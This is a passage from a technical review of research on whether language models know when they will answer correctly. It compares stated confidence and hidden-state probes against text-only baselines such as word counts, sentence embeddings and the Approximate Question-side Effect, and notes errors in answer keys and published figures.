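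The LegalBench sample pools 38 tasks, one for each type of contract clause. A question's length and wording may identify its task, and the regression can learn Gemini's accuracy on each task from the training data. Suppose Gemini's accuracy were 90% on half of the tasks and 70% on the other half. A classifier that recognized only which half a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.656, close to the observed 0.662, even though it could not distinguish between questions from the same half.

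The type of clause is a legitimate surface feature, so the text classifier's advantage would still count. But that advantage would mostly reflect average accuracy on each task. To see how much of it remains for individual questions, a researcher would have to compute the AUROC within each clause type or keep whole types out of the training data. Pooling the clause types may also explain why the AUROC for Gemini's confidence fell below 0.5. If Gemini answered yes more often on the types where it was less accurate, its overall AUROC could be below chance even if its confidence ranked answers correctly within every type.

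On SQuAD, the question features were nearly useless for predicting whether GPT-4o was correct, with an AUROC of 0.502 against 0.731 for its confidence. But the 19 features miss things that any reader would notice. An invented example is "Who coached the team that season?", which has an ordinary length and form but can't be answered without its passage. A model can predict from the text alone that it will get such a question wrong, without any self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting acknowledge that removing context probably left more questions ambiguous or unanswerable. The average judgment of all the models scored 0.751 on the same questions, slightly better than GPT-4o's own.

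Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, an earlier report from the same project, suggested that a small classifier trained on difficulty labels would probably match the models' confidence on SQuAD. The 19 features fall well short of matching it, though a text encoder might come closer.

Moran and Whiting do not report how much confidence adds to the question features, but their table implies a minimum in some rows. A classifier given both could ignore the question features and rank answers by confidence alone. With enough training data, adding confidence should therefore raise AUROC by at least the AUROC of confidence minus that of the question features. This difference is about 0.23 for GPT-4o on SQuAD, 0.10 for Mistral on OmniMath and 0.09 for Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD. The question features are a very weak baseline, however, and topic, fame or shared difficulty could account for all of these gains.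 On LegalBench, MATH and MMLU-Pro, the table implies no useful minimum, so confidence may or may not add anything.

### What the model's reasoning adds

The paper's main result is that a trivial classifier matches or beats the model's own judgment on three of the six benchmarks. This result comes from the 40-feature version of the classifier, which adds the model's reasoning about its confidence. That version clearly beats the model's judgment on LegalBench, MATH and MMLU-Pro. It also scores slightly higher on SQuAD for Claude 3 Haiku, but not for GPT-4o.

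Moran and Whiting conclude that the reasoning contains information that the final yes or no leaves out. That seems right, but it is different from finding that a classifier outperforms the yes or no using only the question text. The model wrote the reasoning, so any self-knowledge it has could show up there. If a model hedges more when it can't recall a fact, a count of hedges would pick up the kind of information that a surface-feature baseline is meant to exclude. The 40-feature classifier's better performance is therefore compatible with the model having more self-knowledge than its yes or no conveys.

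A model that reasons first may also attempt the task, and could even solve it, before giving its estimate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) avoids this on 1,140 Python tasks by testing only models that do not reason first or have their reasoning switched off. Every model in that experiment overestimated its success rate, but the study, like most in this literature, does not compare the models' estimates with a text baseline.

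In the classifier with all the features, the length of the model's reasoning about its confidence has the largest weight, and longer reasoning predicts a wrong answer. This is probably partly because harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* finds that the length of a model's solution has a rank correlation of 0.49 to 0.57 with other models' error rate on two sets of competition problems. The correlation is about as strong (0.48 to 0.59) among problems the model solved.

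In some cases, a classifier using the text of the answer attempt predicts errors even better, with an AUROC of 0.858 on SciCode. Comparing it with stated confidence is unfair, though, because the model gave its confidence before making the attempt. When Moran and Whiting added the 21 reasoning features to those from the question and the attempt, the AUROC on SciCode fell to 0.731, most likely because 61 features are too many for 421 questions.

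### The advantage of graded answers

The regression trains on the model's graded answers, about 800 of them for Gemini on LegalBench, while the model states its confidence without having seen any grades. Fitting a regression to the confidence number alone would help little, because it could only keep or reverse the order of the answers. Reversing the order on LegalBench would turn 0.474 into 0.526. Grades help the classifier because it has many features and can learn which ones go with errors on that benchmark.

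A classifier that learns this way may fail on new material. Moran and Whiting tested transfer only for the classifier that uses features of the reasoning text, and on five of the benchmarks. It scored 0.62 to 0.77 when trained and tested on the same benchmark. Between MATH and OmniMath, it scored 0.64 in one direction and 0.68 in the other. It scored 0.67 when trained on SQuAD and tested on LegalBench, but only 0.51 in reverse. Scores for all other pairings were near 0.50.

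*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of transfer for question text, with a stronger classifier. The researchers used an OpenAI text encoder to convert each question into 3,072 numbers and trained a logistic regression on tens of thousands of graded TriviaQA answers. They compared the classifier with the model's stated confidence from 0 to 100, first on new TriviaQA questions and then on five other data sets covering birth years, the countries cities are in, Olympic medals, simple arithmetic and mathematical word problems.

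| Model | Text classifier, TriviaQA | Confidence, TriviaQA | Other data sets where confidence scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.502 | 1 of 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.759 | 0.580 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.807 | 0.643 | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.790 | 0.619 | 1 of 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.570 | 1 of 5 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.789 | 0.515 | 1 of 5 |

On TriviaQA, the classifier outscored stated confidence by at least 0.16 for every model. A good text encoder trained on plenty of graded answers is evidently a much stronger baseline than 19 handwritten features. The classifier's scores fell on the other five data sets, and on arithmetic it scored below the stated confidence of all six models. Its arithmetic score for DeepSeek R1 Distill was 0.337, so what it had learned from trivia ranked the questions worse than chance. The stated confidence of Llama 3.3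 70B, the largest model, outscored the classifier on all five of these data sets, with 0.913 against 0.449 on arithmetic.

Stated confidence could still add information on TriviaQA, even though it predicts correctness less well than the classifier does. Its better performance on arithmetic doesn't establish self-knowledge, because the model's confidence could reflect only that "What is 5 plus 2?" is easier than a sum with long numbers. A classifier trained on a few hundred graded sums would probably learn the same thing.

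Recent models' confidence estimates have less room to improve through the use of past results. *Confidence Comes from Experience* tests methods that use a model's record of past successes and failures. In one set of tests, the better of two such methods raised AUROC from 0.809 to 0.834 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 0.851 to 0.860 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Ties and narrow ranges

With yes-or-no confidence, all answers with the same reply are tied, and the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of yes replies on right answers and the share on wrong ones. The AUROC can therefore understate how well the model's internal evidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose this evidence follows two bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, with centres one standard deviation apart. If the model reported the evidence in full, the AUROC would be 0.76. If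 it said yes to everything above the midpoint between the curves, the AUROC would be 0.69. If its cutoff were low enough to say yes to 95% of its right answers, it would also say yes to 74% of its wrong ones, and the AUROC would be 0.60. The regression in Moran and Whiting's study loses little in this way because it can give nearly every question a different score.

Asking 20 times restores some of the detail, since the share of yes answers can take 21 values, but it helps only on questions where the reply varies. The published scores also may not use all 20 replies. The paper's text defines the model's score as the share of yes answers, but the caption of the results table describes it as a binary self-assessment. If the published scores come from single replies, ties hurt the models' results more.

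Even a scale from 0 to 100 leaves many ties. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its replies. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B used eight values on a set of film-review sentences and gave exactly 95% in more than half of its replies.

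Breaking these ties doesn't seem to improve the ranking much. Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced each written number with an average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. This raised the number of distinct values per data set from at most 12 to at least 630, but average AUROC over four data sets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 25 pairs of model and data set. Combining several signals shrank the largest tie from 58% of cases to 3%, which made the scores finer but didn't improve the ranking. So ties on a 0–100 scale probably don't account for gaps as large as those on TriviaQA, though a yes-or-no reply can lose much more to ties.

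Ties matter more when a score depends on a cutoff. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) proposes checking whether confidence varies with correctness at all before computing anything else. On 452 two-choice items, 15 of 20 frontier models passed this check. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed because it kept its answer on 23 of its 24 errors. Cacioli also split the 0–100 confidences of 33 other model runs at each model's median. Of these runs, 31 passed when ties at the median counted as high confidence, but 28 failed when ties counted as low.

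Confidence that hardly varies is also a problem in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026). Lee showed six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The standard deviation of each model's confidence was between 5 and 13 points. The correlation between confidence and correctness ranged from −0.27 for GPT-4o to 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, the only model with a significant positive correlation.

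Lee partly attributes DeepSeek V4's near-zero correlation to its narrow range of stated confidence. But a narrow range alone cannot lower the correlation, because dividing every confidence by ten would change neither the correlation nor the AUROC. It matters only when the differences are so small that rounding hides them. GPT-5.6 Sol had the widest range of the six models and also showed no detectable correlation. The larger limitation is that the study has only three texts. If a model reports less confidence on one text and also misjudges it more often, a baseline given only the identity of the text could reproduce the resulting correlation.

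### Errors in the answer key

Grading errors favor the trained classifier, because it can learn which topics have a faulty answer key and is then tested against the same key. The model's confidence has no such advantage, and it loses credit whenever it is high on a right answer that the key marks wrong.

In September 2026, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reported an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 TriviaQA questions. The researchers calculated both figures after correcting the answer key, which raised measured accuracy from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet. Four of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors were correct. If the model's confidence in those four was typical of its right answers, leaving them marked as wrong would have lowered the AUROC from 0.96 to about 0.82. The researchers checked only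 the answers marked as wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answers marked as right.

The corrected figures are high, but the study has no surface baseline. The text classifier of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reached 0.76 to 0.85 on TriviaQA with other, mostly small models, so 0.5 is probably the wrong baseline for these figures. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, too few to train a classifier on.

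Grading faults can reverse a conclusion. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper described DeepSeek-R1's confidence as strongly inverted, with a correlation of −0.80. In one part of the test, R1 had declined to answer 71 of 72 questions, but the software recorded the refusals as confident answers and the grader counted them as errors. In the same part, 83 of the 168 errors recorded across all models were correct answers, such as "H₂O" written with a subscript where the key had "H2O".

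### Models released since mid-2026

Researchers testing the newest models tend to report confidence without comparing it to a text baseline. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, repeating each question three times. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers and got 17% of them wrong. Fable 5's confidence varied more.

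Sánchez's published counts are enough to calculate a rough baseline. Each question in the test has two to five linked look-ups by design. The AUROCs below come from ranking answers by number of look-ups alone, fewest first, and from ranking them by confidence, using the four bands Sánchez reports (below 60, 60–79, 80–89 and 90–100).

| Model and folder | Number of look-ups | Confidence band |
|---|---|---|
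| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents only | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Fable 5, relevant documents only | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Fable 5, full folder | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The number of look-ups does better in three of the four rows, but this is only suggestive. The bands hide any differences within them, which is why GPT-5.6 Sol scores exactly 0.50 in the top row. The number of look-ups is also the designer's label, which a text classifier would have to infer from the wording. There are only 41 different questions, and Fable 5 made just 13 errors when it had only the relevant documents.

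The grades are uncertain too, because Sánchez's automatic grader rejected some right answers over the format of a date or an amount. Across all six models with the full folder, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more under the original grades. Under a provisional regrading, the share fell to about 50%.

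## Hidden-state probes against text-only baselines

A model that states 95% confidence in everything may still have hidden states that differ between its right and wrong answers. Probes trained on those states often detect the difference, with AUROCs of 0.8 or more. The text-only baseline matters even more here than for stated confidence, because a probe trained on graded answers can learn which kinds of question the model gets wrong, just as a text classifier can.

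### Training a probe

As the model processes a question, every layer computes a vector for each token of the prompt. Each token's vector draws on the tokens before it, so the vector at the last token can summarise the whole question. The researcher saves that vector before the model writes anything, then lets the model answer and grades the answer. A few hundred or thousand graded questions are enough to train a classifier that predicts from the saved vector whether the answer will be correct. The researcher then tests the classifier on new questions.

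The probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use is about as simple as a probe can be. They average the vectors that came before right answers (μ₁) and those that came before wrong answers (μ₀), and take the difference w = μ₁ − μ₀ as a direction. A new vector h gets the score

(h − μ) · w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint of the two averages. The score is high when h lies on the side of the right answers.

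The same vector also encodes topic and question type, because the model uses them to produce the answer. The answer to a question starting "In what year" should begin with a number, and the answer to one starting "Is it true that" should begin with yes or no. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 science questions right and 30 of 100 history questions, and one entry of the vector is 1 for science and 0 for history. That entry averages 0.75 over right answers (90 of 120) and 0.125 over wrong ones (10 of 80), so w has a large component pointing toward science. If no other entry differs, the probe only ranks science above history, yet its AUROC is 0.8125, the same as in the earlier example where confidence depended only on the difficulty group.

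### Text-only baselines, from weak to strong

Prompt length is a single number and the weakest baseline in common use. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) counts the words in each question and gives less weight to words that appear in many questions, so "Olympics" matters more than "the". A regression on these counts can learn that the model tends to answer Olympic questions incorrectly, but it can't detect that two questions are similar if they have no words in common. Sentence embeddings address this by using an encoder to turn each question into a vector, with similar vectors for questions that have similar meanings, even if their wording differs.

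Topic and category labels add human knowledge about the question, such as whether it concerns an obscure fact. The strongest text-only baseline would probably be a text encoder fine-tuned on the graded answers, rather than a fixed encoder with a small trained classifier on top. Fine-tuning could teach the encoder distinctions that a general-purpose embedding doesn't capture well, such as whether a question has several valid answers. The comparisons below use weaker baselines, so the probes' advantage may partly come from surface features that those baselines miss.

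Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, shows how much the choice matters. The study counts only what a probe adds to the strongest of four text baselines. Its main test set has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Some concern well-known facts, some obscure facts, and some events from after the model's training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, got 62% of the well-known questions right, 33% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of the recent ones. These are the accuracies of various predictors of whether its answer would be right:

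| Predictor | Accuracy | Probe's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "wrong" | 70.0% | 12.4 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 76.7% | 5.7 |
| Length, year mentioned and similar features | 77.3% | 5.1 |
| The same, with subject label | 77.9% | 4.5 |
| The same, with subject and category labels | 80.0% | 2.4 |
| Hidden-state probe | 82.4% | |

The probe's lead shrank from 12 points to about 2, which is less than the variation between test folds. On the obscure questions alone, the probe scored 2.5 points below the best text baseline. Probes on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, small models from Google and Meta, had similar leads of 1.7 and 2.4 points on the full set.

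### The Approximate Question-side Effect

Seo and colleagues propose a way to measure surface information without having to list the shortcuts by hand. The three main shortcuts, described earlier, are incomplete answer keys, domain and question type. Domain and question type can greatly affect accuracy. On ParaRel, a collection of simple facts in 31 domains, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy is near 0% in some domains and near 100% in others. On Mintaka, a set of crowdworker-written trivia questions, the model gets 73% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those with numerical answers.

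Their measure, the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), is the score of a classifier that sees only the question. Seo and colleagues pass each question through sBERT, the small text encoder mentioned earlier, and train a classifier on its output to predict whether LLaMA will answer correctly. They then estimate the model's self-awareness by subtraction:

A(φ(s_M)) ≈ A(φ(s)) − A(φ′(s′)).

Here s is LLaMA's hidden state, s_M is the part of it that concerns LLaMA itself, and s′ is the vector from sBERT. The classifiers φ and φ′ have the same design but are trained separately, and A is their AUROC or accuracy. The last term is the AQE.

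To weaken the shortcuts, Seo and colleagues also tested versions of the data without certain question types, or with different domains in training and testing. HotpotQA asks questions that link two facts, and Explain, their own data set, asks for descriptive answers. These are the AUROCs for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Data set | Version | AQE | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
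| ParaRel | new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka | no yes-or-no or numerical questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 |
| Mintaka | the same, with new domains | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA | original | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.122 |
| HotpotQA | no two-option questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain | original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain | new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

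The most striking result is on ParaRel, where a tiny encoder with no access to LLaMA reaches an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.888 for the hidden-state probe. The probe's score is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it first appears. When the test domains are new, the encoder's AUROC falls almost to chance and the probe's drops by 0.18.

Two of the published figures appear to be wrong. Seo and colleagues print a difference of 8.54 points for the original Mintaka set, but their AUROCs, 77.09 and 66.67, differ by 10.42. The printed number is 77.09 minus 68.55, and 68.55 appears elsewhere in the paper as an accuracy on another data set, HaluEval. The AQE for the original HotpotQA is 70.14 in one table and 68.37 in another, and 68.37 is also the AQE for HaluEval. Using 70.14 would make the difference 10.4 points instead of 12.2.

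The Mintaka correction affects one of Seo and colleagues' conclusions. They report that the difference grows when they remove shortcuts, and infer that the probe then relies more on information about the model. On Mintaka the corrected difference hardly changes, and on Explain it falls by more than half.

### Does AQE isolate self-knowledge?

AQE assumes that sBERT is too small to store many facts, and that whatever it does store is therefore independent of what LLaMA stores. This doesn't follow, because the few facts that a small encoder learns from its training text are likely to be the most common ones, which larger models also store. In practice this overlap may do little harm, because information that two unrelated models share is not specific to either.

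A more serious risk is that sBERT misses information in the question that LLaMA's hidden state captures. Seo and colleagues argue that sBERT captures simple properties such as domain about as well as a large model does. But judging how famous a minor politician is, or how hard a problem is, takes more knowledge. LLaMA can encode these properties without encoding anything about its own chance of success, and the subtraction would include them in the measure of self-awareness.

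A probe can lose its lead over a text-only baseline when the baseline uses a stronger encoder. On TriviaQA, the text classifier of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues outscored their probe for five of six models. When they replaced the classifier's logistic regression with boosted decision trees, which can combine features in more complex ways, it scored higher for all six, with AUROCs of 0.834 to 0.898 against the probe's 0.734 to 0.826. Their probe is deliberately simple, and a more flexible one might have done better. But if they had compared the probe only with sBERT, its results could easily have looked like evidence of self-knowledge.

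Seo and colleagues describe the difference between the two classifiers' scores as a marginal contribution, a term from Shapley analysis, which divides a result among the factors that produced it. A marginal contribution compares a set of inputs with the same set plus one more. Here one classifier receives the sBERT vector and the other receives the hidden state, so the subtraction compares two separate inputs. Measuring the AUROC increment from adding the hidden state would require a classifier that receives both.

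The size of the difference also depends on the baseline. Suppose that surface information and model-specific information are independent, that the hidden state contains both, and that each follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. Then Φ⁻¹(AUROC)² for the hidden state is the sum of its values for the two signals, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ used earlier. Subtracting the surface part gives 1.214² − 0.939² = 0.592 for the original ParaRel, or an AUROC of 0.78 for the model-specific signal alone. For the new domains it gives 0.534² − 0.190² = 0.249, or an AUROC of 0.69. The difference therefore roughly doubles, from 0.06 to 0.13, even though the model-specific signal is weaker. Real data won't fit these assumptions exactly, but the example shows that differences over such unequal baselines can't be compared.

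A low AQE on new domains means that the rules the encoder learned on the old domains don't carry over. The test questions may still contain shortcuts. For example, LLaMA's accuracy may vary a lot between the new domains, and a probe could pick up some of that variation through a more general feature such as fame.

Seo and colleagues also test token confidence after telling the model to answer in one word. Without that instruction, the first token often repeats the question's subject or begins a sentence, so its probability is a poor measure of confidence in the answer. On the original ParaRel, one-word confidence had an AUROC of only 0.692, far below the text baseline. On new domains it reached 0.731, above both the text baseline and the probe. This is an advantage of token confidence, which has almost nothing to learn from the training domains. But a single number can rank easy topics above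 hard ones, which weakens Seo and colleagues' argument that confidence is mostly free of question information because one number is too little to hold it.

### Word counts and difficult mathematics

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on mathematics and programming problems. They used validation data to choose the layer, the token position and the strength of the penalty on large weights, then tested each probe once. The mathematics results below are averages over three benchmarks: MATH, the school-level word problems of GSM8K, and the 2025 AIME, an American competition. The Qwen models answered each problem once, always choosing the most likely token. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, answered each problem five times, and the majority answer counted.

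| Model | Probe | Word counts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe scores higher than word counts in every row, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B it scores lower than length. The hidden state almost certainly encodes length, so this probe probably failed to extract information that the state contains. A small neural network on the same states scored 0.75.

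Some of these averages also depend on very few errors. GPT-OSS at high effort solved 28 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, so the ranking of one of its two errors can change the AIME score by 0.5 and the three-benchmark average by about 0.17. The decline from 0.78 to 0.64 as reasoning effort rises may therefore be partly noise, although a separate test on about 3,000 competition problems shows a similar decline.

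That separate test also suggests why the probe beats word counts. Each problem has a difficulty score based on how students did on it, and Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict either that score or the model's own success rate. For the students' score, the rank correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 with the probe and 0.72 to 0.74 with word counts. For the model's success rate, they were 0.40 to 0.64 with the probe and 0.25 to 0.47 with word counts.

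The probe beats word counts by 0.09 to 0.15 at predicting how difficult a problem is for students, which is a property of the problem and involves no self-knowledge. Its lead is only slightly larger, 0.15 to 0.19, at predicting the model's own success. Much of that lead could come from the hidden state encoding the problem better than word counts do. Another large model's hidden state would be a harder baseline to beat, because it would encode the problem just as well.

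In one result from Lugoloobi and colleagues, a probe predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than students' scores did, at every level of reasoning effort. The model must therefore encode something about the problems that their difficulty for students doesn't capture. That could be self-knowledge, or information about which problems are hard for many language models but not for students.

### Removing a feature by regression

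A researcher can also try to remove a surface feature from the hidden state and see whether the probe still works, rather than compare the probe with a baseline. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) does this with prompt length. Qwen3-4B wrote programs for 444 LiveCodeBench programming tasks and passed the tests on the first attempt 40% of the time. The hidden state just before it began writing has 2,560 entries. For each entry, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting its value from the number of tokens in the prompt, then subtracted the prediction. Di Cicco used only the training tasks to fit the lines and choose the layer, and repeated the whole procedure on 50 random splits.

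| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with length removed | 0.842 |
| Length only | 0.657 |

Length accounts for little of the probe's success. Di Cicco emphasizes that the probe's 0.842 is well above the length baseline's 0.657, but if the subtraction had removed length completely, the relevant comparison would be with 0.5.

The subtraction removes only linear effects of length. If an entry of the hidden state rises with the square of length, subtracting a linear fit leaves the curvature, and the probe can still distinguish medium-length prompts from very short and very long ones. The subtraction can also remove too much. The hidden state may contain real information about the model's weakness on long problems, and any part of that information that rises linearly with length is lost.

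The larger limitation is that length is only one feature. LiveCodeBench's tasks are also labeled easy, medium or hard. If the three groups were equally large and Qwen passed 80%, 30% and 10% of them, which also averages to 40%, a predictor based only on the group would have an AUROC of 0.82, close to the probe's 0.842. Word counts reached 0.86 on this benchmark for one of the models in Lugoloobi and colleagues' study, though that study used other models and a looser definition of success. Di Cicco's result rules out length as the main explanation, but not wording or difficulty.

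### A larger signal in one small model

The small models in Kazei's study look more different from one another on two standard trivia sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. Kazei took balanced samples, half right answers and half wrong ones, and again compared each probe's accuracy with that of the strongest text baseline. The figures are averages over 30 samples:

| Model | Probe's lead on PopQA (points) | Probe's lead on TriviaQA (points) |
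|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |

Taking the best of 29 layers gives the probe a small unfair advantage. When Kazei shuffled the labels so that there was nothing to learn, the probe's lead averaged only about 0.6 points.

Most of Llama's lead remained when Kazei repeated the test using only questions that the model tried to answer. It fell to 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA. Kazei excluded refusals because the original lead could have reflected them instead of self-knowledge. Llama declined to answer 63% of the PopQA questions, while Qwen3-1.7B declined fewer than 2%. Since a refusal counts as not correct, a probe could do well just by detecting that the model is about to refuse.

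Kazei's results are some of the better evidence that a hidden state can contain more information than the question's text, but the text baselines are weak. For Llama on PopQA, Kazei had only 131 right and 131 wrong answers to train and test on. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their probe worked well with 160 examples, but a classifier based on word counts probably needs many more. The baselines also leave out popularity, although Kazei used PopQA's popularity figures to select the questions.

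Fame alone doesn't easily explain why Llama's lead is so much larger than Qwen's on the same questions. Kazei suggests training is responsible, because Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they tended to answer confidently and wrongly. Comparing the two Qwen models makes size an unlikely explanation, but Llama and Qwen differ in many other ways.

### Transfer to new data sets

A probe that has merely learned which topics go badly on one data set should fail on another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe on TriviaQA and tested it, without retraining, on the same five other data sets as their text classifier. Each row gives the range over six models:

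| Test questions | Text classifier | Probe | Models for which the probe scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.76–0.85 | 0.73–0.83 | 1 of 6 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58–0.72 | 0.68–0.83 | 6 of 6 |
| Countries that cities are in | 0.66–0.71 | 0.73–0.88 | 6 of 6 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.34–0.53 | 0.78–0.86 | 6 of 6 |
| Olympic medals | 0.57–0.64 | 0.59–0.77 | 5 of 6 |
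| GSM8K | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 2 of 6 |

The reversal after the first row is good evidence that the probe relies on something more general than the text classifier does. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret this as a signal of the model's own competence, but a general sense of how familiar a name is would also transfer from trivia to birth years and cities. For one model, the correct birth-year answers with the highest scores were those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A fame baseline or a text classifier trained on birth-year questions would help separate the two explanations.

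The probe did little better than chance on GSM8K, so the direction it learned from trivia doesn't predict success on word problems, but another direction might. Lugoloobi and colleagues, who trained on mathematics, got much better results on a mix of benchmarks that included GSM8K. Even among factual questions, directions can be quite specific to the data set. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained separate probes on their smaller data sets, most of the directions were nearly at right angles to one another.

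A probe can fail to transfer even when it can't use shortcuts in the question. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) paired each of 500 medical exam questions once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. The probe had to tell which answer was right, so the question's topic and length were no help. It judged answers supplied by the researchers and didn't predict whether the model's own would be correct. Across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, AUROC fell by about 0.10 when the wording changed from textbook prose to other styles, such as a doctor's notes or casual speech. It fell by 0.03 for new medical specialties, and by 0.12 and 0.21 for questions from two other exam collections. The researchers also rewrote questions from the second collection in the original format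 and found that format didn't explain the drop. A probe can evidently depend on features of a data set that no list of question shortcuts includes.

Accuracy can understate how well a probe transfers between data sets, because it depends on a cutoff, and a cutoff from one data set may be wrong for another even if the ranking remains good. For Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, the trivia probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.835, but its accuracy was only 52% with the cutoff also set on trivia. Kazei reports that, measured by accuracy, Llama's probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when it moved between data sets, while Gemma's fell below that baseline. A poorly placed cutoff may partly explain Gemma's result.

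### Information that is present, used or reported

A successful probe shows that a classifier trained on graded answers can predict correctness from the hidden state. If it also beats a strong text baseline, the state contains information that the baseline misses. Neither result shows that the model uses that information. The probe is not part of the model, and the later layers may not use the direction it found.

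Testing whether a model uses the information a probe detects requires changing the hidden state. Kazei did this for refusals in Qwen3-1.7B, using two probes that distinguished upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers about equally well (89.4% and 88.9% accuracy). One probe read the final hidden state after the model had rescaled it, and the other read it before. On questions the model had answered wrongly, Kazei pushed the hidden state along each probe's direction at the same strength and checked whether the first word of the answer became a typical refusal opening such as "As". This happened 92% of the time with the first direction and 41% with the second. A direction's predictive accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences behavior.

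The direction that predicted correctness had no such effect. When Kazei pushed hardest along it, 17% of 30 wrong answers became right, whether the push was toward "right" or "wrong". Most of these changes were on the same few questions, where the model had already been close to the right answer. This is only weak evidence that models in general don't use such a direction to answer, because Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states held little information about correctness beyond what the question's text provided.

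A model's stated confidence may also leave out information that a probe can read. For Ministral 8B on TriviaQA, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.734, while the model's stated confidence was near chance. But their text classifier beat both, so the stated confidence left out even information that anyone could have learned from the questions and a set of graded answers.

Some models in that study answered "I don't know" unprompted, and their probe scores on those questions were especially low. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction also captures confidence. But they had counted these replies as wrong during training, so the probe had partly learned to predict them. Obscure names could also cause both the low scores and the "I don't know" replies.

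A probe does not always extract more information about correctness than the model's own output provides. Mishra and colleagues also asked each model whether the supplied medical answer was correct and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This score predicted correctness about as well as the probe of the model's hidden state did.

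## Comparisons with difficulty held fixed

A baseline classifier has to learn difficulty from surface features, and the effect of any difficulty it misses can be mistaken for the model's self-knowledge. Matching avoids the classifier by comparing right and wrong answers only on equally hard questions, so difficulty can't explain higher confidence in the right answers. The result depends on how closely the questions match in difficulty.

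### Pictures of known difficulty

In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) made their own test pictures so they could precisely set a measure of difficulty called stimulus strength. In the contrast task, the model sees two patches of visual noise and says which has the higher contrast. A larger difference in contrast makes the stimulus stronger and the question easier. In the size task, the model picks the larger of two circles. In the shape task, it says whether a rounded square is more angular or more round, and strength is the shape's distance from the point where that particular model switches between the two answers.

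Confidence here is the gap between the model's logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) for the two possible answers. A gap of 1 makes the favored answer about 2.7 times as probable as the other. The first three number columns below are AUROCs.

| Model and task | Strength | Confidence | Both | Odds ratio within bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
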